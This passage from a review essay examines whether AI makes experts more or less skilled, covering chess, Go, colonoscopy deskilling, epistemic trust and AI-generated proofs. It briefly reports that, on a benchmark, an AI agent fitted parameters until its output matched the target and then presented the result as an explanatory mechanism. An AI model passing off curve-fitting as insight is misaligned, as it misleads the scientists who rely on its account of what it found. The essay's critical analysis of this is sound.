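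The teachability filter uses a version of AlphaZero from earlier in its training as a student. This student initially picks the final version's move in fewer than a fifth of the positions involving the concept. The researchers train it on some of these positions and check whether it then does better on others. For comparison, they also train it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

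The novelty filter compared 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with the same number from human games. The researchers extracted from each set the basic activation patterns that combine to represent its positions. They kept a concept only if they could rebuild its vector more accurately from AlphaZero's patterns than from the human ones, however many patterns they used. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the previous filter, leaving fewer than 2% of the original concepts.

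The novelty filter compares how one network responds to two sets of games. It doesn't test what players know, so they may already be familiar with a "novel" concept. One concept that passed involved provoking the opponent into a weakening pawn move, which human players also do. The more unusual part was a queen sacrifice several moves later that worked only because of that weakness.

### Four grandmasters

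The researchers taught the concepts through examples, without naming them. In one example, most players would keep attacking the exposed black king. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to regroup on the other side of the board. This plan is slow, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage.

Four of the world's top grandmasters each solved 12 or 16 puzzles covering three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's analysis of the same puzzles, and then solved an equal number of new puzzles on the same concepts. The percentages below are as published, and the counts are calculated from them.

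| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |
| All four | 25% (13 of 52) | 46% (24 of 52) |

All four grandmasters improved, though one improved by only one puzzle. The study's main weakness is that it had no control group. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, or the grandmasters may have learned that the answer in this kind of test tends to be a strange-looking move. To rule out these explanations, the researchers could have shown some grandmasters AlphaZero's analysis of unrelated positions, much as they did with the student network.

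An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. The grandmasters often mentioned that move in their comments on the later puzzles but then chose another, so the scores may understate what they learned. But agreeing with AlphaZero on a puzzle does not necessarily mean playing better chess, and nobody measured whether the grandmasters' results improved afterwards.

The grandmasters' comments are some of the best evidence that they understood the ideas. One grandmaster first suggested a natural developing move with the bishop but, after seeing AlphaZero's line, explained that its bishop move was clever because it provoked Black to advance a pawn that White could later attack. The same player solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards. Another concept, playing for space while behind in material, did not transfer. A grandmaster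 found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but rejected AlphaZero's move in a later puzzle because Black had a reply that seemed to keep the extra material.

The grandmasters probably learned something, but 52 puzzles in each round can't show how much of it was about the concepts. The published version appropriately describes the teaching as only a proof of concept.

### Professional Go players

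There is much more data on the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, beat the champion Lee Sedol, and programs of similar strength became available within about a year. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game. Professionals compete without a computer, so the games show what they can do alone, though most presumably train with one.

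The researchers used KataGo, another superhuman program, to score each move:

quality = 100 − (chance of winning after KataGo's best move − chance of winning after the player's move)

If the best move gives a 52% chance of winning and the player's move gives 49%, the score is 97. Average move quality changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. Players also departed from all previously recorded games earlier than before.

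Shin and colleagues define a novel move as the first move that makes a game differ from all earlier games. Before the AI programs arrived, novel moves scored 0.61 points lower than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, novel moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, which left novel moves 0.09 points behind. Professionals therefore became much better at departing from known play, although novel moves were still no better on average than other moves.

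They may simply have memorised what the programs play. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- They removed the 40% or so of moves that matched KataGo's choice. The remaining moves improved to a similar extent.
- They looked at later moves. By move 21, 99% of games are unlike any earlier game, so players can't be following a memorised sequence, yet quality also rose for moves 21 to 50.
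- They looked at replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's choices. These improved too.
- They added 600,000 moves from games between AI programs to the records, dated just before 2016. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

Together these tests make it unlikely that players only memorised whole sequences. They are weaker evidence against copying on a smaller scale. A player can learn a pattern for one corner of the board from a program and use it in a position that is new as a whole, and another program may recommend a move that differs from KataGo's first choice. The last test is also limited because 600,000 moves amount to only about 10,000 openings of 60 moves, a small sample of what players could have seen while training.

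Applying a borrowed pattern well in a new position takes skill, so players' borrowing doesn't undermine the finding that they improved. The evidence that AI caused the improvement is good but indirect, because there was no comparison group of professionals without access to the programs. Still, it is hard to think of another reason for the quality of play to rise so suddenly after 66 years with little change.

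### Keeping a strategy after the machine has gone

Knowledge that one expert gains from a machine lasts only if others learn it too. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues tested this with 1,155 members of the public in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025; published in *Nature Communications* in 2026).

Participants made ten moves through a network of nodes joined by links, and each link gained or lost them points. The most obvious strategy is to take the best link available each time, which earns at most 2,000 points (ten gains of 200). A better strategy is to accept three losses of 50 to reach a part of the network where links are worth 400, which can earn 3 × (−50) + 7 × 400 = 2,650 points. Participants saw only the links leading from their current node, so they couldn't tell in advance that the losses would lead to larger gains.

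The researchers formed 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three of the eight players in the first generation were programs that had already learned the better strategy through practice. Each player in later generations used average scores to choose a player from the previous generation as a teacher. They watched that player's solutions, copied them, and then tried for themselves. They knew that some players might be machines but not which ones. Nobody saw the same network twice, so players could not reuse a memorised route.

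Only one of the 600 people in the all-human populations discovered the better strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In the populations that began with machines, 90% of the next generation chose to learn from a machine. By the last generation, three generations after anyone had watched a machine, nine of these 15 populations still had the strategy and six had lost it.

"Still had the strategy" is a fairly low bar, because it depended on the scores of each generation's top performers. The average advantage over the all-human populations fell from about 405 points in the first generation of learners to 229 in the last. About 30% to 50% of each generation of learners could state the strategy in writing, compared with almost nobody in the all-human populations. Later players never saw these written statements and had only the moves to learn from. Some people may have used the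 strategy without being able to describe it, and others never learned it.

Brinkmann and colleagues propose three conditions for a machine's discovery to become part of what people know:

1. It is hard for people to find by themselves. Otherwise the machine makes little difference.
2. People can learn it and pass it on.
3. It is visibly better, so that people choose to learn it.

The experiment was designed to meet all three conditions, so it shows that a discovery can survive when they hold, but it doesn't show how often real discoveries meet them. Most of the evidence that each condition is necessary comes from outside the main experiment. In pilot experiments, people found simple strategies without help and failed to learn ones that needed long, precise sequences of moves. In a computer simulation, the machines' contribution disappeared when players learned from a random player instead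 of the best performer.

AlphaFold is their example of a system that fails the second condition. It predicts protein shapes better than people can, but it has not given biologists a new intuition for how proteins fold. A biologist may learn a lot about one protein from its predicted shape but will still need AlphaFold for the next one.

| Discovery | Hard for people to find? | Learnable? | Visibly better? |
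|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting early losses | Yes, 1 person in 600 found it | Yes, for many people | Yes, players saw average scores |
| AlphaZero's chess concepts | Probably, since grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles | Partly | Yes, to players who trust its analysis |
| AlphaFold's method of prediction | Yes | Not so far | Yes, where experiments confirm the shapes |
| The natural slope of a knot | Probably, since nobody had considered it | Yes, it is a short formula | Yes, it led to a theorem |

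The third condition will probably cause the most trouble in science. A player in the experiment could compare scores immediately, but a biologist may wait years to find out whether a machine's hypothesis was better than a colleague's. In *How AI can contribute to human cultural evolution* (Max Planck Institute for Human Development, 2026), Eisenmann presents the results as an alternative to the fear that AI will make people more dependent, provided that people can understand its discoveries. That is reasonable, but understanding a discovery is not enough if nobody can yet tell whether it is right.

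### A fall in detection in Poland

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. One aim is to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's skill is usually measured by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

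Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021. The system marks possible polyps on the screen during the examination. As part of a larger trial, the centres used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and in the three months after. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

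The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The plausible range for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Adjusting for patients' age and sex barely changed the result.

More seriously, the patients may have differed in other ways. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, partway through the study. This freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. For more than a third of patients, the researchers did not know why the doctor had ordered the examination. If the new patients were less likely to have adenomas, the detection rate would have fallen without any change in the doctors' skill.

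The detection rate on days with AI also fits this explanation. It was 25.3%, below the 28.4% from before the system arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance it had already worsened. But a change in patients would also lower the rate both with and without AI.

The fall was largest at the two centres with the highest initial rates, which could be regression to the mean. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped show whether they were searching less carefully. Doctors found almost the same number of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, per examination (0.062 before and 0.063 after). If doctors became worse at finding adenomas, there is no sign that they missed more of the most dangerous ones, although these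 were too rare for the study to rule it out.

A drop in attention on days without AI is a more plausible explanation than a loss of skill, because doctors with decades of experience seem unlikely to forget how to find polyps in three months. Budzyń and colleagues themselves suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused. That would still harm patients, but it should be easier to reverse than a true loss of skill. In their reply to critics, Budzyń and colleagues describe the study as hypothesis-generating.

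### Newer studies from Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. Six were experienced, and seven had performed between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies. Across 5,013 examinations, the study measured how often a doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm wide. The Polish study used a different measure, so only the changes within each row of the table are comparable.

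| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% (AI still in use on other days) |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% (AI removed) |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% (AI removed) |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 2, so a lasting loss as large as the Polish one is unlikely, but a smaller one is possible.

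AI helped the less experienced doctors while they were using it, but they apparently learned little from it. The group seemed to keep over half of its improvement, mostly because the three doctors with the lowest initial rates did a smaller share of the examinations. They performed 299 of the group's 678 examinations in the first phase and 56 of 476 in the last. Once the researchers accounted for who performed each examination, almost none of the gain remained.

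Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the doctors in their own study had stopped. Deskilling might therefore disappear once doctors stop using AI. A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), doesn't fit this explanation well. In a hospital that installed AI in half of its examination rooms, detection without AI did not decline over three years and 4,712 matched examinations. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved, while the others stayed the same.

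The Japanese result comes from a single hospital. The accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), notes that the study included no beginners and that some of the researchers had helped develop the AI. The doctors could also have improved over the three years for other reasons.

*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the study, notes that doctors found more than twice as many invasive cancers without AI as with it, and also more large adenomas. It suggests that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. But distraction could explain the whole difference only if it made doctors miss more than half of the cancers they would otherwise have found. It seems at least as likely that the two groups of patients differed despite the matching. The letter is more convincing when it warns generally that a detection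 rate can rise because doctors find more tiny growths, without any improvement in the skill that protects patients.

Together, these studies give little reason to think that AI causes a large and lasting loss of skill among experienced specialists, though a temporary drop in attention remains possible. *Augmentation or erosion?* likewise concludes that the existing evidence can't establish how large or lasting such harms are.

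### Lost practice and lost feedback

AI can erode a skill by reducing how often people practise it. Part of the skill in colonoscopy is moving one's eyes over the whole surface of the bowel, and Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when AI was on. In a letter published with van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov argue that doctors may wait for the machine's markings instead of searching systematically.

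AI can also improve or worsen the feedback people get. Suppose a doctor working alone would notice 70 of 100 polyps, and an AI marks 90, including 25 of the 30 that the doctor would miss. If each mark appears after the doctor has inspected the area, the doctor learns about those 25 misses. If the marks appear immediately, the doctor can't tell which polyps they would have missed, and may become overconfident because polyps look obvious once marked.

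The timing of AI help may explain why Go professionals improved clearly while the results for colonoscopy are mixed. Go players choose their moves without help and use a program after the game to find their mistakes, so they still practise the whole skill. In colonoscopy, the AI is present during the procedure. The two activities differ in many other ways, so this is only a plausible explanation, but researchers could test it by varying when doctors see the AI's marks.

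Some loss of skill may be acceptable. Van de Sande and colleagues prefer the term "skill reallocation", because doctors who put less effort into spotting polyps may put more into exposing the whole surface of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. They compare this to using calculators and autopilots. The argument is strongest when the tool is reliable and always available, and people use the freed attention well. There is no sign that they did in the Polish study, where detection with AI was no higher than it had been before the system arrived. Van de Sande and colleagues accept that people need enough unaided skill to cope when the machine is unavailable or wrong, and recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately.

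### Skills that never form

Experienced doctors who learned to find polyps before AI arrived could lose that skill, but a beginner who trains with AI from the first day may never acquire it. The limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* describes an editorial's warning that trainees could come to depend on detection aids, which would hide their lack of skill until they had to work without them. The American Gastroenterological Association's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports that, in a survey of 124 American doctors who had used such a system, a quarter worried about relying on it too much. Such worries are widespread, but they are not evidence that the problem exists.

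A comparison before and after exposure can't detect this problem, because a beginner has no earlier skill to compare with. It can also mislead. The less experienced Norwegian doctors had 17 months more experience on average in the last phase than in the first. If they would normally have improved in that time, an unchanged detection rate would mean that AI had held them back. Other research suggests that detection levels off after a few hundred colonoscopies, in which case an unchanged rate would be normal. All of these doctors had performed at least 100 examinations before the study began, so none were true beginners.

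A better study would randomly assign new trainees to learn with or without AI and then test all of them without it. The same design would work for doctoral students. Half could spend a year starting each project from a machine's list of hypotheses, while the other half wrote their own list first. All of them would then propose explanations for a new set of results without help, and specialists who didn't know each student's group would judge the proposals. Such judgements are noisy, so it would be better still to use results whose explanation other laboratories had established but not yet published.

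## Relying on results that nobody fully understands

Experts who keep all their skills still rely on many results they could not check themselves. They did so long before AI, so this can't always be a mistake. Whether it is reasonable in a particular case depends on their other grounds for believing the result.

### What experts already take on trust

The philosopher John Hardwig argues in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that a person can have good reasons to believe a claim without having evidence for it. Suppose a cancer researcher has studied a drug and found that it does nothing. A patient who knows that the researcher is competent has a good reason to believe this, but the patient's evidence is about the researcher, not the drug. The patient may be unable to repeat, judge or even understand the studies. Hardwig thinks the patient should defer anyway, because people who insisted on working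 everything out for themselves would have cruder and less reliable beliefs.

Experts are in the same position within their own fields. Hardwig's main example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and five groups then went through more than two million pictures to find 47 events of the right kind. No author could have done the experiment alone, and many would not have known how the team got a given number in the paper. In Hardwig's view, either a physicist can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the group knows it.

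According to Hardwig, a chain of trust must end with someone who has the evidence. For each number in the physics paper, somebody on the team could presumably explain where it came from. There may be no such person for a neural network's prediction. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) points out that people understand the procedure for training a network well, and students use it in their first course, but nobody can survey all the factors that govern what the trained network does. Knowing the training procedure therefore gives an expert little reason to believe a particular output.

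A long record of correct outputs is a better reason to trust a network. Hardwig would call this evidence about the network, not about the claim. Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, rejects that distinction but keeps the rest of Hardwig's account. In Almassi's version, experts depend on each other but still have evidence for what they believe. This fits better with Bayes' rule, under which a reliable AI's flag raises the probability of pneumonia just as a shadow on the X-ray does. It also makes it easier to see when trust adds no evidence. If ten scientists accept a hypothesis because the same model suggested it, their agreement is no stronger evidence than the model's suggestion.

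A track record is useful only to people who can assess it. Nguyen (2020), in *Cognitive islands and runaway echo chambers*, describes fields in which only experts can recognize other experts, because outsiders have no independent test. Anyone can check a weather forecast against the weather, but only specialists can judge whether a model's ideas about an obscure disease have been good. If those specialists come to depend on the model for their own ideas, fewer people will be able to judge it.

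### When opacity does no harm

Many philosophers worry about opacity, the inability to follow how a system reached its output. Duede (2022) argues in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* that opacity often doesn't matter. If scientists use a network's output only to find a promising hypothesis, and then justify the hypothesis by other means, the justification is as rigorous as it would have been without the network. The theorem about knots is a clear example, because the network that led mathematicians to it appears nowhere in its proof.

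This seems right about the theorem, but it applies to less of science than it might appear to. Duede accepts that opacity matters when scientists treat the output itself as a claim to knowledge. A biologist does this when using an AlphaFold structure without doing an experiment, and the A-Lab's developers did so when they relied on software to identify their compounds. Scientists in this position have to rely on the system's track record, which may be a poor guide to an unusual protein or a disordered crystal.

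People can also start treating a model's suggestion as evidence without deciding to. Duede's argument applies to the claim that itraconazole and atenolol work together, which a laboratory tested, but not to GPT-4's mistaken explanation of why they do. A reader could easily accept that explanation along with the tested claim.

An opaque model creates a harder problem when it chooses which ideas anyone examines. Each test may be sound, but scientists also draw conclusions from the whole set of tests. Suppose a model picks 100 compounds for a laboratory to test, 90 synthetic and 10 from plants, and nine of the synthetic ones work but none of the plant ones do. The laboratory could too easily conclude that plant compounds are unpromising. If they worked just as often as synthetic ones, all ten would still fail about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). The laboratory also can't tell whether the model picked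 so few because plants are unpromising or because its training data contained hardly any.

Scientists' hunches are opaque too, and have always decided what gets tested, as a defender of Duede could point out. But different scientists have different hunches, so one laboratory often tries what another ignored. If most laboratories use the same few models, they are more likely to ignore the same things.

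### Illusions of understanding

The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett have made the best-known version of this argument. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, sort scientists' hopes for AI into four roles:

- An Oracle reads the literature and suggests hypotheses.
- A Surrogate replaces data that are hard to collect, for example by simulating people who take part in psychology experiments.
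- A Quant analyses datasets too large or complicated for people.
- An Arbiter reviews papers and predicts which findings other laboratories will be able to repeat.

Scientists find these roles attractive because they hope to get more done with less bias. Messeri and Crockett worry that scientists who treat AI as a trusted colleague may believe they understand more than they do, though they don't oppose all use of AI in research. They think better models won't solve this problem, and more human-like ones could make it worse.

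They describe three such illusions. The table sets each beside the nearest thing that researchers have measured since.

| Illusion | What the scientist wrongly believes | Nearest measurement | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanatory depth | That they understand a result better than they do | Pathologists who were more confident in their AI-assisted estimates had relied on the AI more | Whether they overestimated their understanding |
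| Exploratory breadth | That they are exploring every testable hypothesis, when they explore only those that suit AI tools | Papers that used AI covered a 4.63% smaller range of topics | Whether the scientists thought the range was complete |
| Objectivity | That an AI tool has no standpoint, or represents every standpoint | 26 language models almost never predicted that an effect would be absent | Whether the people using such models know this |

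The measurements give some support to the idea that AI tools share blind spots, but they are much weaker evidence of illusions, which are mistakes scientists make about themselves. About half of the scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues had noticed AI steering their own work towards safer projects, which counts slightly against the illusion of exploratory breadth. Messeri and Crockett cite experiments in which people trusted AI more when a task seemed objective or difficult, or when they had a lot to do. These conditions describe scientific work well, but trusting a tool is different from overestimating one's own understanding.

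The illusion of explanatory depth would be fairly easy to test directly. Researchers could ask scientists to rate how well they understand a result, write out an explanation without help, and then rate their understanding again. If the ratings fell further among those who had reached the result with AI, that would be good evidence for the illusion.

Hardwig's physics example suggests a reply to Messeri and Crockett. Each of the 99 authors understood only part of the experiment, and the physics was no worse for it. On this view, individual understanding can shrink while the group's knowledge grows. The reply works well when somebody in the group understands each part, but it doesn't apply to a result that nobody understands.

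### Good predictions and few insights

A model that predicts well may not explain much. *EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 26 unsolved or partly solved problems from six sciences. For each problem, an AI agent received puzzling observations and had up to four hours to run experiments, mostly on computer simulations. It then submitted a mechanism in two parts, a written explanation and a program that made predictions.

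Geng and colleagues scored the program's predictions on new data. To measure insight, they worked with scientists in each field to write 306 yes-or-no questions about what a mechanism explained or established. For a problem about Antarctic ice, one question was whether the mechanism explained why ice deforms differently when squeezed and when stretched. Two AI judges decided which questions each mechanism could answer and whether it broke any basic assumption of the field. The human scores come from scientists' existing work on the same problems.

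| | Predictive accuracy | Insight questions answered | Problems where the mechanism broke a basic assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human scientists | 48.8% | 69.7% | 0 of 26 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.4% | 42.4% | 15 of 26 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | 29.4% | 10 of 26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.9% | 36.2% | 15 of 26 |
| Kimi K3 | 28.8% | 25.2% | 16 of 26 |

On average, the best two agents were slightly worse than scientists at prediction, although the abstract describes the agents as surpassing them. The gap in insight was much larger. In one problem about how an animal forages, an agent adjusted the strength of connections between neurons until the output matched the target, then presented the result as a mechanism.

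The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents. Some of the questions came from insights that scientists had already published, and the human entry for those questions was the published work itself. An agent that discovered something nobody had asked about got no credit for it. But the experts who reviewed some of the submissions thought the AI judges had been too generous. A fusion researcher preferred Claude Fable 5.1's submission to the others they had reviewed but compared it to the work of a master's student.

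Part of the gap seems to come from what the agents were trying to do. When Geng and colleagues told Claude Fable 5.1 that a good mechanism should also be useful for future research, the part of its score that came from insights rose by 10.0 points on a neuroscience problem and 7.9 on a fusion problem. Giving the model the questions in advance raised that part of the score by 32.5 and 15.8 points. Two problems are too few to show how general this is, and scientists facing a new phenomenon can't supply the questions.

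The judges could also run experiments on each mechanism to see what followed from it. When they could use only what Claude Fable 5.1 had submitted, its insight score fell from 42.4% to 22.7%, so nearly half of the insights depended on the judges' further work. An expert who receives such a mechanism may learn much more from it than the agent did, but has to do that work. A formula that predicts as well as a human theory often explains less.

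### What a proof checker settles

The case for relying on a machine is strongest in mathematics, because a proof can be checked whatever its source. Lean is a programming language in which a person or an AI can write definitions, a theorem and its proof. A small program at its core checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. If the program accepts the proof, it doesn't matter if nobody can follow how the AI found it. Hardwig's chain of trust then ends with a proof that anyone can recheck by running the program, even if no person has ever understood all of it.

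Lean is much stricter than a human reader. Lance Fortnow (2026), in *Complexity and Lean*, gives an example from a classic proof in complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. The proof needs

n^k × 2^(−n) < 1

where n is the length of the input and k is a fixed number. With k = 3, this fails for every length from 2 to 9. On paper, mathematicians pass over such short inputs because they are easy to deal with separately. Lean demands the separate argument. The same proof also uses a combination of simple operations that a computer can obviously do quickly, so obviously that Fortnow had not mentioned it when he explained the proof in 2025. He found that this was the hard part to formalise. (Before he published the post, OpenAI released a Lean proof of a much harder result of the same kind, and he added that readers might want to ignore the whole thing.)

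The checker can't determine whether the theorem is the one people care about. In Lean, for example, subtracting natural numbers makes 3 − 5 equal to 0, because the natural numbers include no negatives. Someone who forgets this can prove a statement that looks right but doesn't say what they meant. Similarly, if a definition of running time left out some of an algorithm's steps, a flawless proof could appear to show that a slow algorithm was fast. A person has to read the statement and its definitions, which are usually far shorter than the proof.

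### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis shows how this work divides in practice. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every combination of values means checking up to 2ⁿ of them. The hypothesis was that no algorithm is fundamentally faster, meaning that for some constant c greater than zero, every algorithm takes at least 2^(cn) steps.

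On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated algorithm with a running time of at most

(n + m)^O(1) × 2^O(n log log n / √(log n))

where m is the number of conditions and O hides constants, as Fortnow (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, explains. The important part is log log n / √(log n), which plays the role of c. It shrinks towards zero as n grows, so no fixed c can work. It does so very slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and the hidden constant set to 1, it is 0.5 when n is 2²⁵⁶ and still 0.31 when n is 2¹⁰²⁴.

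OpenAI also released a Lean proof. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, the computer scientist Stefan Szeider checked its theorem statement and found that it correctly expressed the intended result, though with a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis. He also worked out that the algorithm achieving the main bound tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. The paper had not mentioned this. The refutation is correct, but the new algorithm is no better than exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer. A proof checker would not have revealed this, because it only checks whether the proof establishes the stated theorem.

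Others worked to understand why the result holds. By 28 October, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof with a weaker bound, and Fortnow recommended O'Donnell's to anyone who wanted to understand the argument. A month later, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported a simpler refutation. OpenAI also arranged for Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi, who had introduced the hypothesis in 1999, to study the proof with Ryan Williams.

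People also had to work out what followed from the result. Researchers had shown that many other problems must be hard if the hypothesis is true. Those arguments no longer show that the problems are hard, though Fortnow points out that they may still be. The algorithm also doesn't speed up the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Bernardo Subercaseaux noticed that the result gives a new way to simulate one kind of theoretical computer on another. An AI could have helped with any of this, but somebody had to recognise that these questions were worth asking.

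Fortnow wrote that he had not verified the proof himself but that it was safe to treat the hypothesis as false. This is the kind of deference Hardwig described, and the grounds for it were unusually strong. There was a Lean proof, Anthropic had released its own paper, and two people had understood the argument well enough to rewrite it.

### When the AI supplies the main idea

*A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Khanna, Putterman and Song, November 2026) solved a problem that had been open for decades. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links that connects every point in a network with the smallest total length or price, such as the cheapest set of cables joining a group of towns. The paper's algorithm finds it in time proportional to the size of the network. Researchers had previously matched this speed only with an algorithm that makes random choices.

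Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that three researchers described the main ideas as "entirely generated by AI" and their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying them. It is hard to simplify a proof without understanding it, so their judgement that the result was correct seems well informed. The AI did displace them from coming up with the main ideas.

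Other researchers divide the work differently. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost*, which cites the spanning tree paper, discloses that OpenAI's models helped develop some of the proofs. *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026) reports that its ideas came from discussions with ChatGPT-6 Astra and that the researchers verified everything, including originality. Such statements make clear who takes responsibility for a result, but not how well anyone understands it. A better sign of understanding would be whether the researchers could adapt the argument to a slightly different problem without help.

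### Knowing that a proof is correct and knowing why

Even before AI, mathematicians could check a proof without understanding it. In *Reading Messy Proofs*, Fortnow (2026) recalls spending many hours as a new graduate student in 1985 checking every step of a difficult manuscript. When he began to present it, his adviser, Michael Sipser, stopped him and asked for the intuition. "I had nothing," Fortnow writes. He understood the result only years later, after he and a colleague wrote a different proof of it. He also lists several famous theorems by human mathematicians that he has never fully understood and accepts on trust.

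AI has made results that nobody fully understands far more common. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI released more than 700 manuscripts solving 372 major open problems, though the AI had solved fewer than 10% of the problems it was given. The following month, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalised Riemann Hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, according to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026). Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take just over 600 days.

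One of the October results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for much of her career. Her husband, Aaronson, quotes her first impressions in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). She found the paper so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help, and she called one of its central constructions "alien craziness". When she asked an AI model for two basic properties of one component, it had to piece them together from claims scattered across the paper. She still suspects that a more natural proof exists.

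When one AI explains another's proof in English, the explanation can be wrong even if Lean has verified the formal proof. A reader could then misunderstand why the theorem is true, and because it is true, no counterexample would reveal the mistake. This is probably where the illusion of explanatory depth is most likely to affect mathematicians. They can guard against it by using the explanation to prove something new and checking that proof in Lean.

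### Mathematicians' disagreements

Mathematicians disagree about how much is lost when a proof arrives before anyone understands it. The Association for Human Mathematics condemned OpenAI's October release, saying that mathematicians had not asked for the work. Aaronson thinks this objection is silly and compares it to asking Ramanujan who had requested his identities. But he also wants to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics, because he thinks people who understood the new ideas could find many further uses for them, some practical. He adds that this reason does not apply to anyone happy to leave the understanding and the applications to AI as well.

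Geng and colleagues cite the mathematician Terence Tao for a stronger worry, that finding correct solutions may hinder the discovery of insights. For example, people might stop working on a problem once it is solved. Mathematicians have often developed useful theories while failing to prove something, and an early proof could remove the reason to develop them. The simpler refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis are some evidence against this, since the AI's proof prompted several people to look for a better argument within days. But that result was unusually famous, and many of the other 372 may not attract the same attention.

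Moshkovitz can imagine mathematics becoming "heavenly" for people with vision and creative ideas, because AI could help them check those ideas and carry them out. Fortnow, who is also fairly hopeful, notes that human proofs were often unreadable at first too, that better versions sometimes followed, and that a reader who gets stuck can now ask an AI for help. He expects people, alone or working with AI, to write simplified proofs of at least some of the important results. Some of the human proofs he mentions took years to become understandable, and the October results are only two months old, so it is too early to say how many of the new proofs will become understandable.

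## Ways of presenting machine findings that keep experts reasoning

The software Lean can check a proof that no mathematician has read. Doctors and biologists rarely have a comparable tool, so whether they catch a machine's mistake depends partly on how and when they see its finding. Researchers have tested several ways of presenting findings, mostly with medical cases or with members of the public doing puzzles. There is much less evidence about scientists judging new hypotheses.

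### Who answers first

The simplest design is to have experts record their own answer before they see the machine's. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested this with 153 primary care doctors, who diagnosed skin conditions from photographs, and 623 members of the public, who told melanomas from moles. Some participants answered before seeing the AI's suggestion, while others saw it from the start. Among both doctors and the public, seeing the suggestion first led to worse results when the AI was wrong.

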